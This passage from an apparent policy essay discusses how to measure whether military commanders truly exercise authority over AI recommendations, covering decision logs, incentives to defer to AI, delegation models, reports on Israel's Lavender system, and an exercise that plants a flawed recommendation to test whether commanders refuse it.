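Some of this would fit existing proposals. Richard and colleagues want forces to record when operators reject recommendations, and why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends documenting both system flaws and user mistakes. Alberts called for monitoring an organization's position in the approach space as close to real time as practical. A monthly estimate of how often the program prevails, and on what kinds of decisions, could be part of that monitoring.

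Even a complete log would not establish why a commander approved a recommendation. The commander may have found the evidence convincing, been tired, or wanted to protect their career, which few people would record as their reason. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that commanders who trust their own judgment and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI system can say they used the most advanced tool available.

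Commanders may also sometimes let a recommendation stand without agreeing with it. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate can act without approval, and the superior can reverse the action only at some loss, so the superior tolerates small mistakes and intervenes only when more is at stake. A commander who can veto assignments might similarly leave a drone in the wrong place because recalling it would waste more time than leaving it there.

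It can also be unclear whose authority an operator's acceptance reflects. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who set those procedures. They reason similarly about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said operators spent only seconds on each target, but Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong and argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. If they are right, an operator's high acceptance rate could partly measure obedience to a human superior. A log could include the superior's rule, but an analyst would still have to decide how much of the outcome to attribute to the rule and how much to the program that produced the confidence score.

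Logs also can't show whether the commander would still use a right they have not yet needed. In an exercise, the force could test this by planting a recommendation that would leave the merchant ships without an escort and seeing whether the commander refuses it.
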